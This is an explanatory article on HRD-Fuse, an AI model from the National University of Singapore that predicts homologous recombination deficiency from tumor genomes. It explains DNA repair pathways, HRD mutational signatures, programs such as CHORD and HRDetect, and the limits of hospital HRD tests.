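# HRD-Fuse: an AI model that finds hidden DNA repair defects in tumors

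## What did the researchers announce, and what is the defect?

HRD-Fuse is an AI model that uses a tumor's DNA to predict whether the tumor's cells can no longer repair broken DNA accurately. Jason Pitt's team at the Cancer Science Institute of Singapore, part of the National University of Singapore (NUS), built it and published the work in *Nature Genetics*. NUS announced the model on 1 December 2026 in a press release, *Harnessing AI to decode tumour DNA and predict treatment response*. Everything here about HRD-Fuse comes from the press release, not the journal article.

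HRD-Fuse analyzes a tumor's whole-genome sequence, which covers nearly all of its DNA, not only its genes. The model combines four broad classes of DNA change to predict homologous recombination deficiency (HRD). The team also fine-tuned the model, or trained it further on a new task, to predict whether a patient will respond to platinum-based chemotherapy. Having the defect and responding to platinum are related but not the same, because of how cells repair DNA.

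Doctors look for HRD because tumors with it often respond to platinum chemotherapy and PARP inhibitors. Platinum drugs, such as cisplatin and carboplatin, damage DNA directly, and PARP inhibitors block enzymes that help repair it.

### How a cell repairs a double-strand break

DNA consists of two paired strands, and the sequence of letters on one determines the sequence on the other. If one strand breaks, the other still holds the molecule together and carries the information. A double-strand break cuts both. Radiation and toxic chemicals cause such breaks. They can also occur during ordinary cell division, when the machinery that copies DNA stalls at an obstacle and collapses, leaving a broken end. The 2026 review *Modulation of DNA Damage by Epstein–Barr Virus (EBV)* describes double-strand breaks as arguably the most catastrophic kind of DNA damage, because without accurate repair they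 can kill the cell or produce mutations that lead to cancer.

*Overcoming Resistance to PARP Inhibitors in BRCA-Mutated Cancers* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways that cells repair a break in their DNA. The simplest is to join the two ends directly, which works at any time but often introduces errors. A second method lines up the ends at short stretches of matching DNA letters, typically 2 to 20 letters long, and the DNA between those stretches is lost. Homologous recombination is the accurate method because it copies the missing sequence from an intact template. It therefore operates mainly after a cell has duplicated its DNA and before it divides, when each chromosome has an identical copy to use as the template.

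First, enzymes trim back one strand at each broken end, leaving the other strand as a single-stranded tail. The BRCA1 protein promotes this step and counteracts 53BP1, a protein that shields the ends from trimming and so favors direct joining. Another protein, RPA, then coats the tails and protects them from decay.

RAD51, the central protein in this repair, must now replace RPA. BRCA2 loads RAD51 onto the tail, where the molecules line up into a filament. PALB2, which Shah, Hussain and Seth (2025) call a bridging protein in *Homologous Recombination Deficiency in Ovarian and Breast Cancers*, connects BRCA1 to BRCA2 at the site of the damage. The filament then enters an intact double helix. According to *Structural mechanism of strand exchange by the RAD51 filament*, the tail pairs stably with the intact DNA only where the sequences match, pushing one of the original strands aside into a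 loop. Copying enzymes extend the tail along the template. In most body cells, the extended strand then detaches and rejoins the other end of the break, restoring the original sequence.

The order of these steps matters for treatment. BRCA1 acts early and BRCA2 acts late, so losing one has different effects from losing the other. When cells without BRCA1 also lose 53BP1, trimming can resume and restore some accurate repair. Guo and colleagues explain that losing 53BP1 does little for cells without BRCA2, because they can't use the trimmed ends for accurate repair if nothing loads RAD51 onto them.

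### How a tumor loses the pathway

HRD is the loss of this repair ability in a tumor. A tumor that keeps the ability is called repair-proficient. People have two copies each of BRCA1 and BRCA2, and one working copy of each is generally enough for repair, so a tumor usually has to lose both copies of one gene before repair fails. This can happen in several ways.

In *Pan-cancer landscape of homologous recombination deficiency* (2020), Nguyen, Martens and colleagues built CHORD, a program that recognizes HRD from the pattern of mutations across a whole genome, and ran it on tumors from 5,122 patients with many kinds of cancer. CHORD classified 310 of the tumors as having HRD. In 33% of these, the patient had inherited a damaged copy of a repair gene and the tumor had then lost the stretch of chromosome carrying the healthy copy. In 14%, the first damaging mutation had arisen in the tumor, again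 with loss of the other copy. In 10%, a deletion had removed both copies. These proportions differ a good deal between cancers. In prostate cancer, deletion of both copies accounted for a third of the cases, and more than half of the tumors with HRD had lost the gene through events in the tumor alone.

BRCA2 was lost in 117 tumors, BRCA1 in 54, PALB2 in seven and RAD51C, a relative of RAD51, in six. In the other 126 tumors, about 40%, Nguyen and colleagues could not show that both copies of any of the four genes were gone. Most of these, 109, had one damaged copy. Something else had presumably disabled the second copy. Methylation was the leading candidate, but the researchers had no data on it.

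Methylation is a chemical tag on DNA. When a gene's promoter, the region where the cell starts to read the gene, has enough of these tags, the gene is switched off even though its sequence is normal. In *Constitutional BRCA1 Methylation is associated with high level of tumoral BRCA1 methylation*, Pasanisi, Lamy and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in triple-negative breast cancer, an aggressive form without the three receptors that guide most breast cancer treatment. They had HRD results for 133 tumors from patients at the Institut Curie in France, and 91 were positive. Of the positive tumors, 41 had BRCA1 methylation, 35 had harmful variants in repair genes, and 12 had no identified cause. So in this cancer, methylation was at least as common a cause as mutation. BRCA1 methylation is less common in breast cancer overall, occurring in 9% to 14% of cases according to *Expanding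 the therapeutic scope of PARP inhibitors in breast cancer*.

The same study also offers evidence of how BRCA1 is silenced. About a fifth of the patients had some BRCA1 methylation in their blood, usually around 1%, while most of their tumors had levels above 50%. Of all the heavily methylated tumors, 89% had also lost a copy of the gene. Pasanisi and colleagues take this as a sign that one copy is silenced and the other is physically lost. Inherited variants lead to the same two-step pattern, but with the variant disabling the first copy instead of a chemical tag.

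### Why the loss is a weakness

A tumor that cannot repair DNA accurately accumulates mutations, some of which help it grow. It also comes to depend on whatever repair it has left. This dependence is an example of synthetic lethality, in which a cell can survive losing either of two functions but not both. Li and Zou (2024), in *BRCAness, DNA gaps, and gain and loss of PARP inhibitor–induced synthetic lethality*, trace the idea to the fly geneticist Calvin Bridges in 1922. In 2005, two laboratories showed that BRCA loss and PARP inhibition are synthetically lethal. Drugs that block PARP killed cells lacking BRCA1 or BRCA2 at doses that other cells tolerated. Marconato, De Tommasi and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Homologous Recombination Deficiency in Ovarian Cancer*, cite laboratory results in which cells without BRCA1 were 57 times as sensitive to these drugs as normal cells, and cells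 without BRCA2 were 133 times as sensitive.

This also explains why the drugs can spare the rest of the body. In someone who inherited a damaged BRCA copy, only the tumor has lost both copies. Most normal cells still have a good one, so they can still carry out homologous recombination.

Exactly how the drugs kill cells is not fully settled. PARP1, their main target, binds to breaks in DNA and builds chains of a small molecule, ADP-ribose, on itself and on nearby proteins. The chains help assemble the repair machinery, and those on PARP1 make it release the DNA. The first explanation, from 2005, attributed cell death to the loss of this activity alone. In this account, single-strand breaks stay open, and each becomes a double-strand break when the DNA-copying machinery runs into it. Cells with working homologous recombination use it to repair these breaks, but cells with HRD must rely on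 error-prone joining, and the damage builds up until they die.

The second explanation is trapping. A PARP inhibitor prevents PARP1 from building the chains that would release it from DNA, so the protein stays stuck there and obstructs copying. In support, Li and Zou point out that the drugs that trap PARP most strongly also kill BRCA-deficient cells most effectively, and that mutations in PARP1 can make such cells resistant. If the drugs worked only by blocking the enzyme's activity, removing PARP1 should kill these cells as effectively as inhibiting it.

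Ribeiro, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic evidence for PARP1 trapping as a driver of PARP inhibitor efficacy*, tested that directly in a line of breast cancer cells with a BRCA1 mutation. The cells survived without PARP1's enzymatic activity, but PARP inhibitors worked only if the PARP1 protein was there to trap. The researchers also found a PARP1 mutation that increased the trapping caused by two of the drugs, olaparib and veliparib, without making them any better at blocking the enzyme, and both drugs became more effective. This is strong evidence, but only for one cell line, and the researchers work at AstraZeneca, which sells olaparib and is developing a newer trapping drug. They describe the question as still under debate and cite a recent report that trapping may not be necessary.

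Besides repairing double-strand breaks, BRCA1 and BRCA2 protect DNA where copying has stalled and limit the single-stranded gaps that copying leaves behind. PARP inhibitors make these gaps more numerous or longer-lasting, and gaps that persist into the next round of copying become double-strand breaks. Li and Zou think that several of these mechanisms probably operate together. Cells without BRCA function are vulnerable under any of these explanations, so there is reason to look for them whichever is right. But if part of a drug's effect comes from gaps and stalled copying, a test that measures only failed recombination will miss some of what determines which patients respond.

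Platinum drugs bind to DNA and form crosslinks, most of them between neighboring letters on one strand and some between the two strands. *Convergent adaptive architectures linking chemoresistance and radioresistance in chemoradiotherapy* describes how cisplatin's crosslinks stall the machinery that copies DNA. Once there are more crosslinks than the cell can repair, the stalled sites collapse into double-strand breaks. Carboplatin works in much the same way but binds to DNA more slowly.

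Nucleotide excision repair, a system separate from homologous recombination, removes most platinum damage. According to *Platinum cross-resistance after first-line PARPi maintenance in ovarian cancer*, this process creates double-strand breaks, which need homologous recombination to repair them. Crosslinks between the two DNA strands need it too. HRD therefore makes a tumor more sensitive to platinum, but a tumor with HRD and very active excision repair may still resist it. A tumor that regains homologous recombination also loses less of its sensitivity to platinum than to PARP inhibitors. This is a good reason to train a model on platinum response itself, as Pitt's team did, instead of inferring the response from the HRD result.

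### Why a gene test can miss it

HRD fits NUS's description of cancer's "hidden vulnerabilities" because the obvious test, sequencing BRCA1 and BRCA2 to look for harmful variants, can come back normal even when repair has failed. The test misses methylation, which doesn't change the DNA letters. It can also miss a complete gene deletion, because a tumor sample always contains some normal tissue. If the tumor has no BRCA2 left, the only BRCA2 in the sample is the healthy gene from the normal cells.

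The best numbers come from the Netherlands, where doctors for a time had to test for HRD before choosing a particular PARP inhibitor for ovarian cancer. Witjes, de Hullu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of homologous recombination testing in ovarian carcinoma*, collected the results of 695 successful tests, most of which look for large-scale damage to the chromosomes. HRD was present in 241 tumors. In 157 of those (65%), sequencing had found no harmful variant in any of six repair genes, including BRCA1 and BRCA2.

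Some of the 157 could be false alarms. To check, the researchers looked for methylation in tumors without a gene variant. They found it in 38 of 100 that had tested positive for HRD (31 with silenced BRCA1, seven with silenced RAD51C) and in none of 144 that had tested negative. This strongly suggests that a good part of the hidden cases are real. The other 62 HRD-positive tumors may have causes that nobody tested for, or the HRD test may have been wrong. There is a hint of test error, because when eight laboratories examined the same ten tumors, their results were less consistent for the tumors without a known cause.

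A gene test can also suggest HRD in a tumor that doesn't have it. Eleven of the Dutch tumors carried a harmful variant yet tested negative for HRD, although two of them fell just short of the cutoff. Nguyen and colleagues describe an odder case, a patient whose tumor had both HRD and a well-known harmful variant in BRCA1. The tumor still had its second copy of BRCA1 but had lost BRCA2 entirely, and its mutations matched the pattern associated with BRCA2 loss. A clinic using the gene test would have been right that the tumor had HRD, but would have wrongly attributed it to the BRCA1 variant.

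### Four measures of a test

Sensitivity is the share of tumors with the defect that a test correctly flags. The false-positive rate is the share of unaffected tumors that it flags by mistake. For CHORD, Nguyen and colleagues estimated a false-positive rate below 2% and a sensitivity above 94% overall, with lower sensitivity in some cancers, such as lung. A more lenient cutoff raises both figures.

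The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on a choice of cutoff. CHORD reached 0.98 and three of the Dutch hospital tests reached 0.82 to 0.87, but these figures mostly aren't comparable. Witjes and colleagues scored the Dutch tests on how well they picked out tumors with a BRCA1 or BRCA2 variant, so a correct high score for a tumor with silenced BRCA1 counted as a mistake. CHORD's figure also has a weakness, because Nguyen and colleagues left out tumors whose BRCA status was ambiguous. An AUC is only as informative as the labels used to compute it, and tumors with hidden HRD are difficult to label correctly.

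The hazard ratio is the rate of an event, such as relapse or death, in one group divided by the rate in another. A value below 1 means fewer events in the first group. In the French breast cancer study, patients with large or locally advanced tumors died at about three times the rate of those with smaller ones, a hazard ratio of 3.01. The estimate was imprecise because the study had 136 patients, and Pasanisi and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval from 1.25 to 7.24.

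## What marks does the defect leave in a tumor's DNA?

Gene tests look for the cause of HRD, but it can also be detected from its effects on the genome. A cell that has lost homologous recombination repairs DNA breaks with less accurate methods, each of which makes a recognizable kind of error. These errors build up across the genome no matter how the tumor lost the ability, so they can reveal HRD even when no cause can be found. They also remain if the tumor later regains homologous recombination, which makes it harder to predict treatment response from them.

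The defect leaves four classes of mutation: single-letter substitutions, small insertions and deletions, structural variants (also called rearrangements), and copy-number changes. Researchers search each class for mutational signatures, the recurring patterns of mutations that a single cause leaves. Abbasi, Steele and colleagues (2025), in *HRProfiler Detects Homologous Recombination Deficiency in Breast and Ovarian Cancers*, list seven signatures that researchers have linked to HRD: SBS3 and SBS8 (single-letter substitutions), ID6 and ID8 (small insertions and deletions), RS3 and RS5 (structural variants), and CN17 (copy-number changes). Some of these are much better evidence of HRD than others.

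### How backup repair makes errors

The best-studied backup is microhomology-mediated end joining, which depends on an enzyme called polymerase theta. *Beyond Short Microhomologies* (Li and Wood, 2026) describes how it works. Like homologous recombination, it starts from trimmed tails coated in RPA. Two polymerase theta molecules, each holding one tail, strip off the RPA and bring the ends together. The enzyme searches for a microhomology, a few letters on one tail that can pair with letters on the other. Once the letters pair, the enzyme extends one tail by copying the other. If neither tail has a usable starting point, a second enzyme trims the end and the search begins again. Another enzyme then seals the strands. Cells without BRCA1 or BRCA2 rely on this method so heavily that losing polymerase theta as well kills them, according to *DNA Repair Pathways as Determinants of PARP Inhibitor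 Resistance*.

Suppose one strand reads AAC-GTC-TTAGG-GTC-CAT (the hyphens only mark the parts), and both strands break in the middle of TTAGG, between TT and AGG. After trimming, the left tail ends in GTC-TT. The right tail belongs to the opposite strand, where the letters facing AGG-GTC are TCC-CAG. Because G pairs with C and T pairs with A, the GTC on the left tail can pair with the CAG on the right one. The unpaired ends, TT and TCC, stick out, and enzymes cut them off. The cell then fills the gaps and seals the strands, leaving AAC-GTC-CAT. The repaired strand has lost eight letters, five from TTAGG and three from one of the two copies of GTC.

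Comparing the tumor's DNA with the patient's normal DNA can reveal this kind of loss. The missing letters, GTC-TTAGG, begin with the same three letters, GTC, that come right after the gap. A deletion with such a match at its edges is called a microhomology deletion.

These deletions are usually small because polymerase theta uses matching sequences close to the broken end. Li, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Pol θ-mediated end-joining uses microhomologies containing mismatches*, gave the purified human enzyme many different DNA tails and sequenced the products. It overwhelmingly used microhomologies within 15 letters of the end. Most of these matches were imperfect, and Li and Wood argue that the definition of a microhomology should allow for mismatches. If they are right, the usual counts miss some of the deletions the enzyme causes, because they require a perfect match.

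Single-strand annealing is a cruder version of the same idea. Enzymes trim the ends much further, often by thousands of letters, until they expose two long, similar stretches of DNA. These stretches pair, and the cell loses everything between them. Setton, Hadi and colleagues (2023), in *Long-molecule scars of backup DNA repair in BRCA1- and BRCA2-deficient cancers*, searched tumor genomes for traces of this repair, in the form of deletions over 1,000 letters long whose edges were at least 80% alike. Tumors without BRCA2 had about four times as many of these deletions as tumors without BRCA1, and about three times as many as repair-proficient tumors. The typical deletion was about 10,000 letters long. The difference between the two genes fits the order of the repair steps, because single-strand annealing needs the trimming that BRCA1 promotes but doesn't need RAD51, so a cell without BRCA2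 can still do it.

### Small insertions and deletions

COSMIC's *Human Cancer Signatures*, part of a public catalog of cancer mutations, defines small insertions and deletions as gains or losses of DNA, usually 1 to 50 letters long. It sorts them into 83 types by size, the letters involved, and whether they lie in a repeat or at a microhomology.

The signature ID6 best fits polymerase theta's work. It consists largely of deletions with microhomology, and *DNA nicks induce mutational signatures associated with BRCA1 deficiency* gives their length in tumors without BRCA1 as 11 to 50 letters. Li and Wood note that tumors with HRD have more ID6 when they make more polymerase theta. When Nguyen and colleagues trained CHORD on tumors of many types, microhomology deletions with at least two matching letters were the best predictor of HRD. A single matching letter is weaker evidence because DNA has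 only four letters, so one match often happens by chance.

ID8 is a less useful sign of the defect because its deletions probably come mostly from direct joining of the broken DNA ends, which any cell can do. Abbasi and colleagues nevertheless group it with ID6 as a signature of changes at microhomologies. COSMIC's *Mutational Signatures* (2026) lists at least two underlying mechanisms for ID8 but gives the cause as unknown in the vast majority of tumors. It also notes that ID8 resembles mutations caused by radiation.

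Radiotherapy can leave similar deletions, which matters because many cancer patients have had it. In *Mutational signatures of ionizing radiation in second malignancies*, Behjati, Gundem and colleagues (2016) sequenced 12 tumors that had arisen in tissue irradiated for an earlier cancer and compared them with 319 tumors that had never been exposed to radiation. They estimated that the irradiated tumors carried a median of 201 extra small deletions, though the number varied widely. These deletions were similar in length to those in breast tumors from patients with inherited BRCA1 or BRCA2 mutations, and they also frequently showed microhomology.

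Twelve tumors is a small sample, and nobody can prove that radiation caused a particular tumor. But a separate set of prostate cancers included a natural experiment, because one man had radiotherapy to his prostate after the cancer had spread. The irradiated tumor had the excess of deletions, but the metastases, which had left the prostate before the treatment, did not.

Behjati and colleagues suggest two reasons why radiation would have this effect in cells that can still carry out homologous recombination. It may break DNA at times when recombination is less active, or leave damaged ends that recombination can't handle. Either way, the cell uses error-prone joining even though its BRCA genes are intact.

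Radiation can also produce deletions without microhomology. In *Common anti-cancer therapies induce somatic mutations in stem cells of healthy tissue*, researchers sequenced healthy bowel stem cells from three people who had received radiotherapy for rectal cancer. The cells averaged 99 ID8-type mutations in one person and 66 in another. The third person's cells probably came from tissue that the radiation had missed.

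Radiotherapy apparently doesn't often make a tumor look as if it has HRD. Nguyen and colleagues found that deletions with one matching letter were strongly associated with radiotherapy and less so with BRCA loss, which is another reason to count them separately. They then trained a second version of CHORD that counted all microhomology deletions together. The two versions disagreed on only 14 of 3,715 tumors. Five of these had HRD only according to the second version, and all five came from patients who had had radiotherapy. Counting the deletions separately therefore probably removes a few false alarms.

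Other classes of mark can also help distinguish HRD from radiation damage. *Somatic mutations and clonal evolution in normal tissues and cancer development* reports that radiation has no known substitution signature, so microhomology deletions without the substitutions typical of HRD are a reason to suspect radiation. Rearrangements don't always distinguish the two. Behjati and colleagues found more balanced inversions, in which a stretch of DNA is flipped without any gain or loss, in irradiated tumors, but also in tumors with inherited BRCA mutations.

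### Single-letter substitutions

SBS3 is the substitution signature most closely linked to HRD. It comes from copying damaged DNA and, unlike the deletions, doesn't seem to come mainly from repairing double-strand breaks.

When the copying machinery reaches a damaged DNA letter, the cell can get past it in two ways. It can copy from the matching new strand on the sister chromosome, which is accurate but needs BRCA1 and other recombination proteins. Or it can use translesion synthesis, in which specialized enzymes copy straight across the damage and often insert the wrong letter. Chen, Gervai and colleagues (2022), in *BRCA1 deficiency specific base substitution mutagenesis is dependent on translesion synthesis*, tested whether translesion synthesis causes the substitutions that accumulate without BRCA1. They deleted genes in chicken cells, grew the cells for about 100 generations and sequenced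 them. Cells without BRCA1 gained extra substitutions in a pattern like SBS3. Also deleting any one of three translesion enzymes lowered the number, although for one enzyme the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. In cells without BRCA1, deleting 53BP1 restores some accurate repair, and it cut the new substitutions by 71%.

Chen and colleagues also treated the chicken cells with cisplatin. It caused many more substitutions, especially in cells without BRCA1 or BRCA2, but their pattern differed from SBS3. If human tumors respond the same way, it should still be possible to recognize SBS3 in a patient who has already had platinum chemotherapy.

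To see why SBS3 is nevertheless difficult to use, it helps to know how researchers find signatures. There are six possible substitutions, because a change from C to A on one strand is the same event as a change from G to T on the other. Researchers also record the letter on each side. With four possibilities on the left and four on the right, this gives 4 × 6 × 4 = 96 types. They count each type in each tumor and put the counts in a table with 96 rows and one column per tumor. Zito, Parmigiani and Miller (2025), in *Poisson process factorization for modeling mutational processes along cancer genomes*, describe the standard next step, which is to approximate the table as the product of two smaller ones:

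$$N_{ij} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_{ik}\,\theta_{kj}$$

Here $N_{ij}$ is the number of mutations of type $i$ in tumor $j$. Each signature $k$ is a list of 96 proportions, $r_{ik}$, that add up to 1, and $\theta_{kj}$ is the number of mutations that signature $k$ contributed to tumor $j$. None of the values can be negative. An algorithm adjusts both smaller tables until their product is as close as possible to the real counts. It can find the signatures without a prior description of them because different tumors contain the same signatures in different amounts. Researchers then link a signature to a cause by checking which tumors have it, or by reproducing it in cells as Chen and colleagues did.

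Finding a signature in a large set of tumors is easier than measuring it in one. SBS1, which comes from a common chemical change in methylated DNA, falls almost entirely in four of the 96 types, where C changes to T before a G. SBS3 is spread almost evenly across all 96. In the 113 breast cancers that Zito and colleagues analyzed, the median tumor had 4,125 substitutions, or about 43 per type. If SBS1 caused 500 of those, it would add about 125 to each of its four types, which would be easy to see. The same number from SBS3 would add only about five to each type, which is less than the six or seven by which a count of 43 typically varies by chance.

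SBS3 is hard to detect even from the total number of mutations, because SBS5, which builds up with age, is also rather flat. *Deaminase-Driven Reverse Transcription Mutagenesis in Oncogenesis* describes the two signatures as superficially similar. When two signatures have nearly the same shape, an algorithm can estimate their combined total fairly well, but it can't reliably estimate how much each contributed. It could assign 500 mutations to SBS3, or assign most of them to SBS5 instead, and fit the tumor about equally well. CHORD avoids this problem by using the mutation counts directly instead of dividing them among signatures.

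Even a correct finding of SBS3 doesn't prove HRD. *Characterizing Mutational Signatures in Human Cancer Cell Lines Reveals Episodic APOBEC Mutagenesis* recorded the mutations that cancer cell lines gained while growing in the laboratory. A breast cancer line without BRCA1 gained SBS3 together with microhomology deletions and many rearrangements, as expected. But two lines with BRCA1 methylation and two with no obvious fault in BRCA1 or BRCA2 gained SBS3 without many of the other marks. The last two may have had an undetected repair problem, but SBS3 alone can't show whether they did.

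SBS8 is even weaker evidence. According to *Mutational signature SBS8 predominantly arises due to late replication errors in cancer*, it occurs mainly in the parts of the genome that the cell copies last, when less time remains to correct mistakes before it divides. Tumors with faulty DNA repair have more of it, but so do tumors with other kinds of genomic instability.

Abbasi and colleagues tested SBS3, ID6 and CN17 one at a time and found that none consistently separated patients by how well they did after treatment. They counted a tumor as positive if the software assigned even one mutation to the signature, and a higher cutoff might have worked better. Still, the result is a good reason to combine several marks.

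### Structural variants

The most distinctive structural variant in HRD is the tandem duplication, in which a stretch of DNA appears twice in a row, so that ABC becomes ABBC. RS3 consists mainly of these duplications and RS5 of deletions. Among other large rearrangements, Setton and colleagues found no significant difference between BRCA-deficient and repair-proficient tumors in the number of simple inversions or translocations (exchanges between chromosomes), or in seven kinds of more complex rearrangement.

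Tumors with BRCA1 loss have large numbers of tandem duplications around 10 kilobases long (a kilobase is 1,000 DNA letters). Tandem duplications also occur in many other tumors, but there they are typically longer than 100 kilobases. Nguyen and colleagues found that duplications of 1 to 10 kilobases were the best feature for telling BRCA1 loss from BRCA2 loss, followed by those of 10 to 100 kilobases.

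Nilavar, Marin-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *The BRCA1 coiled-coil domain is dispensable for suppression of tandem duplications*, offer an explanation. When the copying machinery stalls at an obstacle, it can restart in the wrong way and copy a short stretch twice. This can leave a broken chromosome with one copy of the stretch on each side of the break. If BRCA1 is present, enzymes trim the ends, and the two copies pair and collapse into one through single-strand annealing, an error-prone repair method that in this case restores the correct sequence. Without BRCA1, the trimming fails, so the cell joins the ends directly and keeps both copies. A cell without BRCA2 can still trim the ends, so it can still remove the extra copy.

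To test this, Nilavar and colleagues separated BRCA1's two functions by making mouse cells whose BRCA1 could promote trimming but couldn't help load RAD51, because it couldn't bind PALB2. These cells were bad at homologous recombination but still prevented the short duplications. The results in mice agreed. All five mammary tumors with no working BRCA1 had the duplication pattern, but none of the five without BRCA2 or the ten with the altered BRCA1 had it. SBS3 was present at similar levels in all three groups.

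The experiments strongly suggest that the duplications come from losing one particular function of BRCA1, and that losing recombination isn't enough to cause them. They don't prove that this function is trimming. Nilavar and colleagues acknowledge that another activity of the same parts of the protein could be responsible, that the role of single-strand annealing is unproven, and that they studied only mouse cells and tumors.

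Nguyen and colleagues call HRD with many short duplications BRCA1-type and HRD without them BRCA2-type, but these names don't establish which gene is defective. CHORD found HRD in 310 tumors, of which 118 were BRCA1-type and 192 were BRCA2-type. Tumors that had lost PALB2 or RAD51C were BRCA2-type, which fits with those proteins acting after the trimming step. Judging by the mouse tumors, a rare BRCA1 mutation that spares trimming would probably look BRCA2-type too.

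Tumors that have lost BRCA2 lack the duplications, but they carry other marks. One is a long deletion between similar stretches of DNA, left by single-strand annealing. Setton and colleagues found another in what they call reciprocal pairs, two new joins that connect the same two distant places in the genome. The tumor has usually lost BRCA1 if short stretches at both places are duplicated, and BRCA2 if they are missing. They checked this in 46 breast cancers with a method that tracks longer pieces of DNA than ordinary sequencing. The paired duplications appeared in 82% of tumors without BRCA1 but in only one without BRCA2. The paired deletions appeared in 71% of tumors without BRCA2 and in four without BRCA1.

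These marks are more useful for identifying the type of HRD than for detecting it. When Setton and colleagues added them to a set of older features, the AUC for telling BRCA1 loss from BRCA2 loss rose from 0.80 to 0.90. The AUC for detecting HRD rose only from 0.97 to 0.98, because small deletions with microhomology already accounted for most of the detection performance.

### Copy-number changes

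The largest marks can cover millions of letters. A person normally has two versions of each stretch of chromosome, one from each parent. Loss of heterozygosity means the tumor has kept only one parent's version. Researchers looking for HRD usually count these regions if they are longer than 15 megabases (15 million letters) but shorter than a whole chromosome. Telomeric allelic imbalance means the two parents' versions are present in unequal amounts in a region that reaches the end of a chromosome but doesn't cross its center. A large-scale state transition is a change in copy number between two neighboring regions that are each at least 10 megabases long. Some hospital tests add the three counts to get a genomic instability score. CN17, the copy-number signature linked to HRD, reflects large tandem duplications.

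For years it was unclear how failed repair led to such large changes, since the small deletions and short duplications typical of HRD barely alter a chromosome's overall structure. The reciprocal pairs may explain how. If one chromosome contains the stretches ABC and another contains DEF, the cell sometimes pastes a copy of E into the first, producing ABEBC and leaving the second unchanged. In other cases the chromosomes swap ends and become ABEF and DEBC. If a daughter cell then fails to inherit one of the swapped chromosomes, it can lose one parent's copy of a large region. Setton and colleagues calculated how long the lost regions would be, and the lengths resembled those of the regions with loss of heterozygosity in real tumors with HRD. They still regard the repair mechanism behind the pairs as provisional.

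Copy-number changes are less specific to HRD than microhomology deletions. Repair-proficient tumors also have them, because chromosomes can break or go to the wrong daughter cell for many other reasons. Abbasi and colleagues found more loss of heterozygosity, in regions of 1 to 40 megabases, in breast tumors with HRD. But they counted a tumor as having HRD if it had either a BRCA defect or a high genomic instability score. That score includes loss of heterozygosity, so their definition of HRD accounts for some of the difference.

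### What exomes and panels miss

Whole-genome sequencing can detect all four classes. An exome covers only the parts of genes that code for proteins, roughly 1% to 2% of the genome, and a panel covers a few hundred genes or fewer. A breast tumor with 4,125 substitutions would have only about 40 to 80 in its exome, an average of less than one for each of the 96 types. Structural variants are even harder to detect with an exome or panel, because most of their edges lie outside the coding regions. Detecting the short duplications that point to BRCA1 loss, as well as RS3 and RS5, therefore requires whole-genome sequencing.

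Abbasi and colleagues tested how restricting the data to the exome affects HRD detection by taking the whole genomes of 145 triple-negative breast cancers and discarding everything outside the exome. HRDetect, a program that uses rearrangement signatures, classified 39 tumors (27%) differently. In most of these, it detected HRD in the whole genome but not in the exome. Their own program, HRProfiler, classified nine (6%) differently. It uses large copy-number changes, microhomology deletions of at least five letters and two groups of substitutions, but not rearrangements or signatures. In three of the nine tumors, it no longer detected HRD because too few microhomology deletions remained.

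Large copy-number changes are still easy to detect in exomes, because sequencing scattered genes is enough to show that several million letters around them are missing. Exomes also reveal microhomology deletions, but fewer than whole genomes do. The comparison somewhat favored exomes, though, because the copy-number results came from the whole genomes before the researchers cut them down to the exome. HRProfiler also reached an AUC above 0.90 on real exomes, but the labels for that test again depended partly on the genomic instability score.

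Panels provide even less data. SigMA, a program designed to find SBS3 in panel data, needs at least five mutations, but only about 37% of breast and ovarian cancers have that many on the large panel used at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. A panel can still measure large copy-number changes if it includes extra markers spread along the chromosomes.

WGS also has technical problems. Ordinary sequencing reads DNA in short pieces, and software has to infer where letters are missing or where distant stretches have joined. Different software produces different results. In a set of breast cancers from another project, CHORD missed some tumors that had lost BRCA1. When Nguyen and colleagues identified the mutations again with the software they had used for CHORD's training data, the HRD scores for those tumors rose, and one score crossed the cutoff.

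## How do existing tests and programs read the marks?

Hospital tests for HRD rely mainly on variants in BRCA1 and BRCA2 and on large copy-number changes, because laboratories can measure both without sequencing the whole genome. These tests often give different results for the same tumor. Researchers have also written programs that use whole genomes. The two best known, HRDetect and CHORD, give the same result for about 99% of tumors, but they can make the same mistakes because they count the same marks. Newer tools have to improve on these two programs.

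### Hospital tests in 2026

The simplest test sequences BRCA1 and BRCA2. It misses causes of HRD such as methylation, and it can find a variant without showing whether the variant is harmful. Laboratories look variants up in databases, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that the result depends on how complete and accurate those databases are. The effects of many variants are still unknown. Davies, Glodzik and colleagues (2017), in *HRDetect is a predictor of BRCA1 and BRCA2 deficiency based on mutational-signatures*, studied 560 breast cancers and found 127 inherited BRCA variants that were common or of uncertain significance. For 56 of these, the tumor had also lost the gene's other copy, so a harmful variant should have led to HRD. Only one of the 56 showed the mutation pattern of HRD, which suggests that most of the variants were harmless.

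The pattern can therefore help to classify a variant. Fortuno, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating breast tumour homologous recombination deficiency status*, found HRD in the tumors of all 27 patients with a harmful inherited BRCA1 variant, but in only 15% of the 232 without a harmful BRCA variant. HRD in the tumor is about 6.6 times as likely if the patient's BRCA1 variant is harmful. This is useful evidence, but not enough on its own to show that a variant is harmful. Eight other patients had BRCA variants of uncertain significance, and six of their tumors had HRD.

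Sequencing more repair genes doesn't help much. In *Integrative sWGS*, Jinga, Duta-Cornescu and colleagues (2025) tested 124 ovarian cancers in Romania and found harmful BRCA variants in 30. Nine of the others had harmful variants in different repair genes, such as ATM and CHEK2, but only three of those nine had the chromosome damage typical of HRD. Foundation Medicine, which sells HRD tests, also warns that variants in these other genes produce many false positives.

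Myriad Genetics' myChoice test combines BRCA sequencing with a genomic instability score. It uses about 54,000 DNA markers across the genome, according to Marconato and colleagues. At many of these markers, the versions a person inherited from each parent differ, so the laboratory can tell where the tumor has lost one version or has more of one than the other. The test is positive if the tumor has a harmful BRCA variant or if the score reaches the cutoff, which is 42 according to the College of American Pathologists' *Homologous Recombination Repair Deficiency (HRD)*.

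The score is the sum of the three counts. A tumor with 15 regions of loss of heterozygosity, 12 of telomeric allelic imbalance and 18 large-scale state transitions scores 45, so it tests positive. A tumor with counts of 14, 11 and 16 scores 41, so without a BRCA variant it tests negative, even though its chromosomes are nearly as damaged. The difference of four could come from chance, or from software missing a few changes in a sample that contains a lot of normal tissue. The sum also treats the three kinds of damage as equally good evidence.

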